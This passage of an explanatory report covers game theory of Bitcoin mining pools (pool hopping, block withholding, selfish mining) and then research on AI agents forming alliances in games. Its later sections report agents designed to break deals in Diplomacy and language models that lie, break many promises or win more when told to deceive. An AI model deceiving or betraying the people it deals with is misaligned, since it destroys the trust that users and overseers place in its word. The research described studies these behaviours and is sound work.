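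Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central operator. Its record of payments is a chain of blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. A miner puts an arbitrary number into a proposed block, runs the block through a scrambling function and checks whether the result is below a target. The only known way to find a number that works is trial and error. Whoever succeeds receives new bitcoins and the users' transaction fees. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the network resets the target so that miners together find a block every ten minutes on average. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the total computing power.

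### The same income, more regularly

*Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) gives the example of a miner with one dedicated computer at a time when a block paid 50 bitcoins. The miner earned 0.595 bitcoins a day on average, but had only a 1.2 per cent chance of earning anything on a given day. The average wait for a block was about three months, however long the miner had already waited, because past attempts have no effect on later ones.

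A pool takes part in the network as a single miner. Its manager hands out tasks, publishes any block that a member finds, and divides the reward. A thousand miners like the one in the example would find a block about every two hours and get 0.05 bitcoins each. Their average income would be the same as before, minus the manager's fee, but their risk would be lower. If a miner supplies a fraction q of the pool's power, the variance of its income falls to q times what it was when mining alone. A characteristic function that counts only average income would therefore show no gain from pooling.

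The manager cannot see how hard the members' computers are working, so it asks for partial proofs, which are results that meet a much easier target than the network's. On average, one partial proof in D is also a full proof, which makes a valid block, where D is the network's difficulty (about 1.7 million in the example). If a block pays B, each partial proof is worth B/D on average. Members cannot produce partial proofs without doing the same search that finds blocks. They also cannot use a full proof to claim a block's reward for themselves, because the proof is valid only for a block that pays the pool.

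### Pool hopping

The simplest way to share a reward is the proportional rule. When the pool finds a block, it divides the reward B equally among all partial proofs that members have submitted since its previous block. If members submitted N partial proofs, they receive B/N for each one.

This is fair as long as everyone mines all the time. But a miner can see how many partial proofs the pool has already received in the current round, and on average D more will follow, however many there have been. A partial proof submitted early in a round will probably share the reward with fewer others. If the pool has already received xD of them, the next one earns on average f(x) times the fair amount B/D, where

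$$f(x)=\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-u}}{x+u}\,du$$

Here uD is the number of partial proofs still to come, and the exponential term gives the probability of each value of u. A partial proof is worth twice the fair amount when x is 0.1, the fair amount when x is 0.435, and 0.6 times the fair amount when x is 1.

A pool hopper therefore mines for the pool until the round reaches 43.5 per cent of its expected length, then mines alone or in a pool with a fairer rule until the next round begins. Rosenfeld calculates that a hopper earns 128 per cent of the normal income with one proportional pool, and 256 per cent if it can always move to the youngest round among ten such pools. This extra income comes from the loyal members. In the worst case, hoppers fill the first 43.5 per cent of every round almost instantly, and loyal members get only 56.5 per cent of their fair income. By 2011, miners had a program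 called bithopper to switch pools automatically. If everyone hopped, each proportional pool would eventually reach the 43.5 per cent mark and have no miners left.

Dividing the reward differently among the same members would not help. Suppose a rule pays a fixed reward B to the members who worked on each block, and a partial proof is worth B/D on average no matter when a miner submits it. The first partial proof in a round has a 1 in D chance of completing the block, and would then receive all of B because there are no others. That chance alone is worth B/D, so it must earn nothing if the round continues. The same then applies to the second partial proof and each one after it. All the money therefore goes to whoever completes the block, which is no better than mining alone.

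To prevent hopping, a pool must either vary the total it pays for each block or pay for work from earlier rounds. Pay-per-share varies the total ("share" is the miners' word for a partial proof). The manager pays B/D, less a fee, for every partial proof as soon as it arrives, and keeps the reward whenever the pool finds a block. The members no longer depend on the pool's luck, but the manager can go bankrupt if the pool finds too few blocks. If the fee is a fraction f of the reward, and the manager accepts a probability δ of ever going bankrupt, it needs a reserve of

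$$R=\frac{B\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2f}$$

With 50-bitcoin blocks and a 5 per cent fee, a manager who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of bankruptcy needs a reserve of 3,454 bitcoins, or 69 block rewards. A manager with a 1 per cent fee and 500 bitcoins would have an 82 per cent chance of eventually going bankrupt. The required reserve does not depend on the pool's size. A pool with 30 per cent of the network's power needs the same reserve as a pool with 1 per cent, but it collects thirty times as much in fees.

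Under pay-per-last-N-shares, a pool that finds a block divides the reward among the last N partial proofs, even if some of them came before the previous block. A partial proof's earnings depend only on how many blocks the pool finds while the next N partial proofs arrive, so no time to join is better than another. If N equals D, 37 per cent of partial proofs earn nothing, 37 per cent earn one payment and 26 per cent earn several. A larger N makes income steadier, but members wait longer to be paid.

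| Rule | What a partial proof earns | Who bears the pool's bad luck | Does hopping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | An equal part of the next block's reward | Members | Yes |
| Pay-per-share | A fixed amount at once | Manager | No |
| Pay-per-last-N-shares | 1/N of the reward for each block found soon afterwards | Members | No, if the pool adjusts for changes in difficulty |

Some managers tried to offer fixed payments without bearing the risk themselves. They paid in full while a common fund lasted and delayed payments when it ran out. Rosenfeld shows that such a fund will eventually reach any level of debt. As the delays grow, members leave, so the pool finds blocks more slowly and the delays grow further, until the pool collapses still owing its members money.

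### Why some miners always gain by switching

These rules divide a pool's income on the assumption that it is proportional to the pool's computing power. Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin Mining Pools*, show that large pools earn slightly more than their proportional share. News of a block takes time to spread, so two miners sometimes publish competing blocks. The network keeps the one that miners extend first and discards the other. A large pool usually builds on its own block and is more likely to find the next one, so its block is more likely to be kept. In a network of two miners with 55 and 45 per cent of the power, the larger miner's share of the income approaches 100 per cent as delays become very long compared with the time between blocks.

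Suppose three miners have equal mining power and share all the income in one pool. However they divide it, the two with the smallest shares receive at most two thirds in total. If these two formed their own pool, they would have two thirds of the power and earn slightly more than two thirds of the income, so they gain by leaving.

The argument also works for more miners with unequal power, provided each has less than half. In any division, some miner receives at least its proportional part, so the others together receive no more than theirs. Because those others have over half the power, a pool they formed without that miner would be the largest and would earn more than its proportional part. The core is therefore empty, as it was for the purchasing agents with 88 dollars to share.

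Because all miners but one seem unlikely to move together, Lewenberg and colleagues also consider smaller moves, in which part of a pool breaks away, or a pool merges with another pool or part of one. If communication inside pools is fast enough, some group still always gains by moving. For example, when there are three or more pools, the two smallest gain by merging. A network of only two miners is an exception, and has exactly one stable division in their model.

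Larger pools have only a small advantage when blocks are far apart, and Bitcoin's blocks are about ten minutes apart but take only seconds to spread. Lewenberg and colleagues expected miners to switch pools more often, and to use software that chooses pools automatically, if Bitcoin had to process many more transactions. Their model includes only average income, but a miner that values steady payments might ignore a gain of a fraction of a per cent.

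### The miner's dilemma

A member can also submit its partial proofs and throw away the full ones, a form of free-riding called block withholding. The pool pays the member as usual but gets no blocks from it. Rosenfeld describes this mainly as sabotage, since an attacker in a pool that shares its rewards also reduces its own pay.

Eyal (2014) showed in *The Miner's Dilemma* that a pool can profit from withholding blocks in a rival pool. The attacking pool registers some of its computers as ordinary members of the rival, has them withhold the blocks they find, and shares the pay they receive from the rival among its own members.

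Suppose that pools 1 and 2 each have 20 per cent of all computing power, the remaining miners are honest, and each pool can send 2 per cent of all power into the other. Income per unit of power is 1 if everyone is honest. If only pool 1 attacks, 98 per cent of the power is still producing blocks. Once the network has adjusted its target, pool 2 earns 0.20/0.98 of all rewards, but it has to divide them among 22 per cent of the power, because it also pays the infiltrators. Pool 1 mines with the 18 per cent it has left, and adds what its infiltrators bring back:

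$$r_2=\frac{0.20/0.98}{0.22}=0.928,\qquad r_1=\frac{0.18/0.98+0.02\,r_2}{0.20}=1.011$$

Pool 1 gains 1.1 per cent and pool 2 loses 7.2 per cent. Miners outside both pools gain 2.0 per cent (1/0.98 ≈ 1.020), more than the attacker, because the network has made blocks easier to find.

If both pools attack, 96 per cent of the power produces blocks. Each pool mines with 18 per cent, collects from its infiltrators, and pays 22 per cent:

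$$r=\frac{0.18/0.96+0.02\,r}{0.22},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{0.1875}{0.20}=0.9375$$

The table gives the income of pool 1 first and that of pool 2 second.

| | Pool 2 is honest | Pool 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 is honest | 1, 1 | 0.928, 1.011 |
| Pool 1 attacks | 1.011, 0.928 | 0.9375, 0.9375 |

Each pool earns more by attacking, whatever the other does. It earns 1.011 rather than 1 if the other pool does not attack, and 0.9375 rather than 0.928 if it does. Yet both earn less when both attack than when neither does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the pools could choose how much power to send, Eyal's formulas imply that each would send about 2.3 per cent and earn 0.928. He finds that two pools always end up worse off in this way unless one of them has more than half of all power, and that the same happens with any number of equal pools. Eyal relied partly on symbolic computation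 to find the equilibrium for two pools. *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* (2021) reports that later work proved that an equilibrium exists.

### Why pools might stay honest

Miners rarely reported such attacks in 2014, and Eyal suggests that the pools had reached an open or tacit agreement. The game has no last round, so a pool can punish an attack later. Suppose that each pool stays honest until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. Let δ be the value a pool places on income in the next round compared with the same income now. Honesty pays if

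$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 1.011+\frac{0.9375\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This is true if δ is at least about 0.15. A pool that cheats gains an extra 0.011 in that round but loses 0.0625 in every later round. Only a pool that gives little weight to the next round, perhaps because it is about to close, would attack.

A round here lasts as long as the victim needs to notice the attack. Based on its partial proofs, pool 2 would expect about 970 blocks in 30 days but find about 880. The gap is almost three times the normal random variation, so a month is long enough to be fairly sure. The attacker's average gain over that month is only about 0.1 per cent, because the figure of 1.011 applies only after the network has adjusted its target. In the two weeks before that, nothing replaces the discarded blocks, and the attacker earns 0.991.

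Punishment is harder with many pools because the victim may not know which one attacked. An honest miner that finds one block a year on average has a 92 per cent chance of finding none in a given month, so a month without blocks does not prove cheating. An attacker can spread its power over many accounts of that size and replace them every month, which hides the attacker but does not increase its pay. Eyal therefore considered the peace between pools unstable, since a single pool could attack anonymously and lead the others to attack too.

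Pay-per-share makes the attack more attractive because pool 2 would pay the infiltrators a fixed amount per share, however few blocks it found. With a 3 per cent fee, pool 1 would earn 1.017 by attacking alone, while pool 2's manager would pay out about 7 per cent more than it took in.

Rosenfeld proposed changing Bitcoin so that only the manager could tell whether a partial proof was also a full one. Members then couldn't withhold only the full proofs. Without such a change, managers can hand out tasks with known solutions and see who fails to return them, but this catches only some attackers and can implicate honest members. Pools can also admit only miners they trust. Eyal thought that an outbreak of attacks might be good for Bitcoin, because it would drive miners out of large open pools into small closed ones.

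### GHash.IO reaches half of all power

A pool with more than half of all computing power can build a longer chain of blocks than all other miners combined. It could then pay for something and erase the payment, or exclude other miners' blocks. In mid-June 2014 a pool called GHash.IO reached that level. Eyal reports that it produced over half of the blocks on one day. Pick (2014) reports in *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* that the price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11 per cent in 12 hours before recovering, although nobody saw suspicious activity on the network.

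Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) considers two reasons not to worry about the dominant pool, GHash.IO. The first is that stealing would destroy confidence in bitcoin, and with it a mining income of about $15,000 every ten minutes, half of which GHash.IO could earn honestly. The second is that GHash.IO did not own most of the computers it directed, so its power depended on holding a coalition together. The post argues that the second reason is not conclusive, because a dishonest manager could use some of the stolen money to pay bonuses to members who stayed.

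Members also had little reason to leave on their own, because each got the full benefit of belonging to a large pool while everyone who owned bitcoins shared the risk. GHash.IO had already promised to stay below 40 per cent and broken that promise in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014).

On July 9, GHash.IO and its owner, the exchange CEX.IO, met Bitcoin developers, investors and other mining companies in London. The organisers' summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), records a voluntary limit of 39.99 per cent. If the pool came close to the limit, it would ask miners to move their machines elsewhere, but nobody could have enforced this. The participants agreed that no technical solution was ready for use. GHash.IO's share of the total fell, but Eyal notes that three pools still produced over half of all blocks in one week of November 2014.

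### Qubic pays for Monero miners

In August 2025 Qubic, a project with its own blockchain, directed its miners to Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom. Qubic reported that it sold the Monero they earned and used the money to buy back and destroy some of its QUBIC tokens and to pay the miners bonuses. It called the campaign a "51% takeover", and several news outlets repeated the figure.

Qubic's share of Monero mining was difficult to check because Monero blocks do not reveal which pool made them. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) identified Qubic's blocks using patterns in the block data, records Monero users collected by monitoring Qubic's network, and keys Qubic published at the end of each week. They attribute 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4 per cent. Qubic's share came close to 50 per cent or briefly passed it in several individual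 hours, but never reached 51 per cent over a day or a week.

A pool's share of blocks in a single hour is weak evidence that it holds a majority of the mining power. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with 35 per cent of the power will find half or more of them by luck in about 6 per cent of hours. Lee and Kim may have missed some discarded blocks, but including them is unlikely to turn 23 per cent into a lasting majority.

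Qubic also tried selfish mining, in which a pool keeps new blocks secret so that other miners waste work on an older part of the chain. Unlike block withholding, this attack targets the whole network, and the pool publishes its hidden blocks later. Lewenberg and colleagues mention that it can be profitable for a pool with more than a third of all mining power. Qubic averaged 28 per cent in the ten periods when it seems to have used the method. Its blocks tended to reach other miners after the competing ones, so it got little help from them. Over those periods and the gaps that followed, the network accepted 11,045 of Qubic's blocks. Honest mining would have produced about 11,505, or 4 per cent more.

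Some of the loss came from mistakes, such as mining two blocks on top of the same earlier one. Monero users also reconstructed some hidden blocks from Qubic's messages to its miners and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting messages and leaving transactions out of the tasks it sent. Lee and Kim could not tell whether the users' efforts had reduced Qubic's income, but its network seemed to become more centralised as it defended itself.

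The 4 per cent loss does not show that Qubic's miners lost money, because Lee and Kim counted only mining rewards and the miners' pay was also linked to the QUBIC token. A coalition can attract members even if it earns less than they could earn separately, as long as money comes in from outside, for instance from people who buy the token because of the publicity. There is little sign of such a benefit in the token's price, which fell by 43 per cent between August 1 and October 17, while Monero's fell by 1 per cent.

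### Pool concentration in 2026

No Bitcoin pool had close to half of all mining power in 2026, but a few large pools still found most of the blocks. The table combines 2025 figures from b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* with two weekly counts from two versions of Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. Based on their block numbers, the weekly counts are from about May and October 2026.

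| Percentage of blocks | 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 30 | 31.6 | 26.6 |
| AntPool | 19 | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| F2Pool | 10 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| ViaBTC | 14.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| SpiderPool | 5 or less | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Three largest together | 63.5 | 58.3 | 64.0 |

Pools mine only about 1,000 blocks a week, so differences of one or two percentage points may be luck. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, another 2026 count, reports that the three largest pools mined about 58 per cent of blocks over the past week, month, three months and year. The identity of the leading pools has changed more than the degree of concentration. Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026) reports that Chinese pools dominated for more than a decade before Foundry, an American company, took the lead.

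The payment rules may help the large pools stay large. Hashrate Index lists forms of pay-per-share for four of the five largest pools in May. The reserve a manager needs does not grow with the pool, so a small pool must cover the same risk from much less fee income.

Small pools can also close. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported in October that the exchange Binance would shut its pool in November and that its miners were likely to move to larger ones. The direct effect should be small, since Hashrate Index had put the pool's share at 0.9 per cent in May.

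All these counts rely on labels that pools put in their own blocks and on the addresses that receive the rewards. They show which pool claims a block, but not whether two pools have the same owner or have secretly agreed to act together.

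## Game-playing agents: alliances, contracts and broken promises

A learning agent has to discover by itself that an ally is useful. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward, such as a point for winning, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind used games to study whether agents that learn only to increase their own reward form alliances, and what makes those alliances last.

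### The alliance dilemma

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games in which total gains equal total losses. With only two players, there is nothing to cooperate on, but with three, two can gain by making the third lose.

Their main example is a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, every player in its own colour. On its turn, a player must give a chip of its own colour to another player or throw it away. When no player has any chips of its own colour left, the player holding the most chips wins one point, and players tied for first share it. If all three throw everything away, each gets a third of a point. If two of them swap chips, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing.

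Suppose A, B and C each have one chip left to play and have received none, and C will throw its chip away. A and B could agree to swap theirs. The table shows A's points first and B's second.

| | B gives its chip to A | B throws its chip away |
|---|---|---|
| A gives its chip to B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| A throws its chip away | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

A gets more by throwing its chip away whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Yet both would be better off if they swapped chips. The mining pools faced the same kind of problem, but here it arises in a contest where the alliance can win only what C loses.

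Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. Hold the other players' behaviour fixed, and write R for what each of two players gets if both cooperate, P if neither does, T for a player that exploits a cooperating partner, and S for the partner. The two face an alliance dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad\text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S$$

If the payoff for cheating a cooperator (T) is greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), greed tempts a player to cheat. If the payoff for mutual cheating (P) is greater than the payoff for cooperating alone (S), a player has reason to fear being the only one to cooperate. Gifting has both problems, but fear alone can prevent cooperation. In Matching, three players, A, B and C, each choose left or right. If one chooses differently from the other two, it gets nothing and they share a point. If C always chooses left, A and B do best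 by both choosing right. Neither could then gain by cheating, but a player that chose right alone would get nothing. Learning agents still ended up choosing left with C, for a third of a point each, unless they started out both choosing right.

To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player. In each game, they fixed one player's behaviour in 11 different ways and checked whether this created an alliance dilemma for the other two. At least one of the 11 did so in 54 per cent of the games.

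### Contracts between learning agents

Three learning agents playing Gifting soon discarded all their chips and ended in a three-way tie. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied the first agent's moves, the first agent learned to give chips, and the two shared the point. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that was certain to reciprocate, but they did not learn to reciprocate reliably among themselves.

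The next experiment let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two agents made matching offers, the game software blocked all their other moves, so the agreement was binding. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to swap chips and shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards kept fluctuating during training. This is expected because any two of them can take the whole point, so the core is empty.

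In another version, an agent could break its contract, but if it had not made the promised move within six steps, it lost a point, which is the most anyone can win in a game. Unlike an exit price, this penalty did not go to the partner. Such contracts were hard to learn. Untrained agents move at random, so they break their contracts, lose points and soon learn never to sign. During training, Hughes and colleagues therefore made agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and later discovered that they gained more from contracts to swap chips. They ended up in two-player alliances, although they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

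In both versions, the game software enforced the contracts. Hughes and colleagues left open whether learning agents could develop a system of contracts without that enforcement.

### Bargaining over teams and shares

Allies in Gifting split the point equally. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents to bargain over the split as well. Five agents played weighted voting games, in which a team could win the reward if its members' combined weight reached a quota of 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the reward was divided as proposed and the game ended, so the deal was binding. If any member refused, there was some chance that the game would end with no reward for anyone; otherwise, another round began.

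One of their examples has weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three agents can win, and so can some pairs. The agent with weight 9 can win with any one of three partners, while the agent with weight 5 always needs two. The Shapley value reflects these options:

| Weight | Share of total weight (per cent) | Shapley value (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 17.1 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
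| 8 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| 9 | 25.7 | 31.7 |

The agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, and Bachrach and colleagues tested them on sets the agents had not seen. For comparison, the researchers wrote one bot that divided the reward in proportion to weight and another that used Shapley values. In a group of five learning agents, each earned about 20 per cent of the reward on average. A bot that took one agent's place earned 17.8 per cent if it divided by weight and 18.5 per cent if it used Shapley values. The bots were simple, though, and could not adapt to the other four agents, which had trained with the bots.

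Over many games, the learning agents' earnings were close to their Shapley values. The match was worse when power was very unequal. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley values predict. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value made no difference, so they did not seem to be misjudging their own strength. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because each agent has to learn while the others are also changing. The rules of the game may also matter. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, which leads to the Shapley value, a failed offer can eliminate the agent that made it, whereas here it can end the game for everyone.

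In a second game, agents moved around a grid. To form a team, they had to stand on the same coloured patch and state how much of the reward they wanted. Their earnings again roughly followed the Shapley value, but they also depended on starting position, which a characteristic function would not show. When the agent with the greatest weight started further from the patches, its share fell because the others had time to agree before it arrived.

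### Two ways to make a deal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much harder test. In this board game, seven players control the European powers before the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They can promise each other anything while negotiating, and no rule makes them keep these promises. All units are equally strong and there is no luck, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which often belongs to another player.

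In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had one neural network that suggested plausible orders and another that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers left these networks unchanged and added two ways to negotiate, both limited to deals between two players about the coming turn.

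In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible deal is peace, which means that neither player may attack the other's units, enter its supply centres or help anyone else to do so. The deal takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, a deal lists all the orders that the two players will give. Each player can propose one deal to each of the others. It then chooses one deal from all those it has proposed or received, and the deal takes effect only if the partner chooses it too. A player that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to someone with a better offer.

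### Choosing a deal by simulating play

An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating a sample of possible next turns, once with both players free to do anything and once with both keeping the peace. It averages its estimated chance of winning in each case and proposes peace if peace gives the higher average.

Deals that list every order are harder to find, because players have at least 10²¹ possible combinations of orders each turn. The agent samples some promising orders for itself and for the partner, pairs them up and estimates what each pairing would do for both players. It then ranks the deals by a rule from the mathematician John Nash. If a deal gives the players winning chances of d₁ and d₂, and they would have q₁ and q₂ without it, its score is

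$$(d_1-q_1)\,(d_2-q_2)$$

provided that both players gain. The product is small if either player gains very little, so the rule favours deals that the partner has a reason to accept.

In an invented example, France has a 16 per cent chance of winning without a deal and Germany has 14 per cent. They consider three deals:

| Deal | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score | Score if Germany has 16 per cent without a deal |
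|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 15 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Germany would lose |
| Y | 18.5 | 17 | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Z | 17.5 | 18 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 |

France would like X best, but Y has the highest score. If Germany could raise its chance to 16 per cent through a deal with Russia, Z would have the highest score, and France would have to accept less. The agents account for such alternatives by simulating the bargaining between all pairs of players and adjusting the no-deal figures accordingly.

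Kramár and colleagues first made all deals binding and played 10,000 games with each mixture of agents that negotiated and agents that did not. The negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as the other agents with peace deals, and up to 2.49 times as often with deals that listed every order. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

### Agents that break their deals

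Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement. They built a "conditional deviator", which makes deals in the same way as the others but uses a partner's promise to predict its move. If Germany has promised to move its army out of Munich, France assumes that Munich will be empty. The agent then compares its best order that keeps the deal with its best order overall, and breaks the deal whenever that looks better. Against agents that always kept their deals and trusted everyone, it won two to three times as often as they did. Even a cruder version that ignored its own promises had a clear advantage.

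The simplest defence was to stop making deals with an agent that had broken one. This greatly reduced what agents gained by breaking deals, but deal-breakers could still have an advantage if few of the other players used this defence.

Sanctioning agents go further. Once a partner j has broken a deal with agent i, agent i chooses its moves for the rest of the game to maximise

$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

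where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much i cares about hurting j. Suppose i could attack j at a cost to both, lowering its own chance from 15 to 13 per cent and j's from 20 to 14. The score rises from −5 to −1, so i attacks. It goes on keeping its own deals, including those with other players.

When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. But the conditional deviator was an easy opponent because it broke deals for the slightest advantage, and so made enemies early in the game.

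Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a more patient deviator, the "learned deviator". It keeps every deal until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a conditional deviator. They tested many pairs of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, to find the pair with which the agent won most often against six sanctioning agents.

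The best version of the learned deviator won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents when the agents made peace deals, and 1.0 per cent more often when their deals listed every order. If every game has one winner, a 1.7 per cent advantage means a winning chance of about 14.5 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for a sanctioning agent. Sanctions removed almost all of the gain from breaking deals, and the learned deviator kept at least 99.7 per cent of the deals it made.

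It was less trustworthy than that percentage suggests, because an agent makes many deals in a game and a single broken one near the end can decide who wins. The learned deviator first broke a peace deal on turn 82, on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. It won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke a deal, but it was probably already well placed in many of them, since it waited until its partners were weak. Unlike the game between mining pools, Diplomacy has a last round, and the threat of punishment weakens as that round approaches.

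### What sanctions require

Sanctions also harm the agent that imposes them. In the example above, agent i gives up two percentage points to punish j, and the other five players benefit from j's losses without giving up anything. An agent that learned only from its own results would therefore have a reason to stop punishing and leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is nearly, but not completely, stable, so cooperation could gradually decline if agents went on learning. They suggest that agents could play repeatedly against the same opponents or keep records of each other's behaviour.

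Diplomacy makes sanctions easier in other ways. The agents know the rules exactly, so they can simulate what a deal would be worth, whereas in a market they would have to guess. A deal covers two players and one turn, and everyone sees the orders afterwards, so the victim learns of a broken promise at once. Block withholding is much harder to detect. A Diplomacy player also cannot leave the game and return under a new name.

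The learned deviator could adjust only two thresholds, and the networks that chose its moves never changed. An agent that could change its whole strategy might find more profitable ways to break deals, so the 1.7 per cent is not an upper limit.

### Language models as allies

In 2022, fixed types of contract were a practical way to let agents negotiate. That same year, Meta's agent Cicero negotiated in plain English and played Diplomacy at a human level, but it needed records of human games and a separate planning system. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave the models a description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary, and let them write messages to each other.

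To measure how reliable the models were, Duffy and colleagues had four of them play France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises that France made, and another checked them against its next orders. The models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi K2) of their promises on average, depending heavily on what they had promised:

| Promises broken (per cent) | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
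|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues think that the models break the promises that would restrict them most. But some apparent betrayals were probably mistakes, which may explain part of the pattern. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to give exactly the right order, and failures to act count as broken promises. In related tests, the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

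As models gained supply centres, nearly all of them rated their relations with the other players as worse. Friendly relations may hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 with negotiation but clearly better without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

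In Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), the most successful models were those that lied and betrayed their partners. This does not show that betrayal made them successful, since better players may also be better liars. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested the effect directly by changing one agent's instructions. Their game is a simplified version of the board game Risk, with four players, secret goals and private talks, and nothing enforces the agreements. With its normal instructions, an agent won 22.2 per cent of games. The changes had these effects:

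| Change to one agent | Games won (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2 |
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3 |
| It should deal with only one partner | 16.7 |
| It should bargain harder | 30.9 |
| It should deceive when necessary | 32.7 |

Alliances were clearly useful even though nobody enforced them. The agent also did better when it deceived the others, and it then kept 62 per cent of its agreements instead of 71. But it did nearly as well by bargaining harder. An agent that stuck to one partner kept 77 per cent of its agreements, though it seemed to win less often (the drop from 22.2 to 16.7 could be chance). In each case the other three agents had their normal instructions, so the deceiver, like the conditional deviator, faced agents that nobody had told to punish it.

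Agents that lied more often did not always break more agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in these games, sent deceptive messages in 31 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the average agent. But it kept 78 per cent of its agreements, compared with 70 per cent for the average agent. Human players kept 65 per cent, so the language models were at least as reliable as people.

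In simpler games, a model's honesty depends heavily on the situation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine leading models announce a move publicly and then choose one privately in six one-shot games. The models departed from their announcements in about 57 per cent of the scenarios, and most did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), every model almost always kept its promises in some games and almost always broke them in others. Where broken promises were most common, agents had already written more than 90 per cent of them into their private plans.

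Broken promises did not always hurt the group. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, five Llama agents broke 98 per cent of their promises and earned 2.99 points each. Five GPT agents broke 97 per cent and earned 2.00 each, which is what agents earn when everyone orders the expensive dish. An agent that chooses allies by their past behaviour would therefore need records from similar games and to know whom the broken promises harmed.

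## Language-model agents choosing their groups

In the game Diplomacy, language models choose allies while they fight a war, so it is hard to tell how well they judge a group. Guo, Wu and Yiu isolate that judgement in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. Six agents have a question to answer, and each decides only whether to stay in its group or move to another. Guo, Wu and Yiu treat this as a hedonic game and measure how often the agents reach a Nash-stable division, in which none would rather move.

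### What a group is worth

Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for each of d skills, such as mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group gets the best score any member has on each skill, because one expert is enough. It also pays a coordination cost that grows faster than its size. If agent i has score c_ik on skill k, group S is worth

$$v(S)=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max_{i\in S}c_{ik}\;-\;0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

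The members split this equally. The paper gives an example with three specialists, whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). The formula gives these values:

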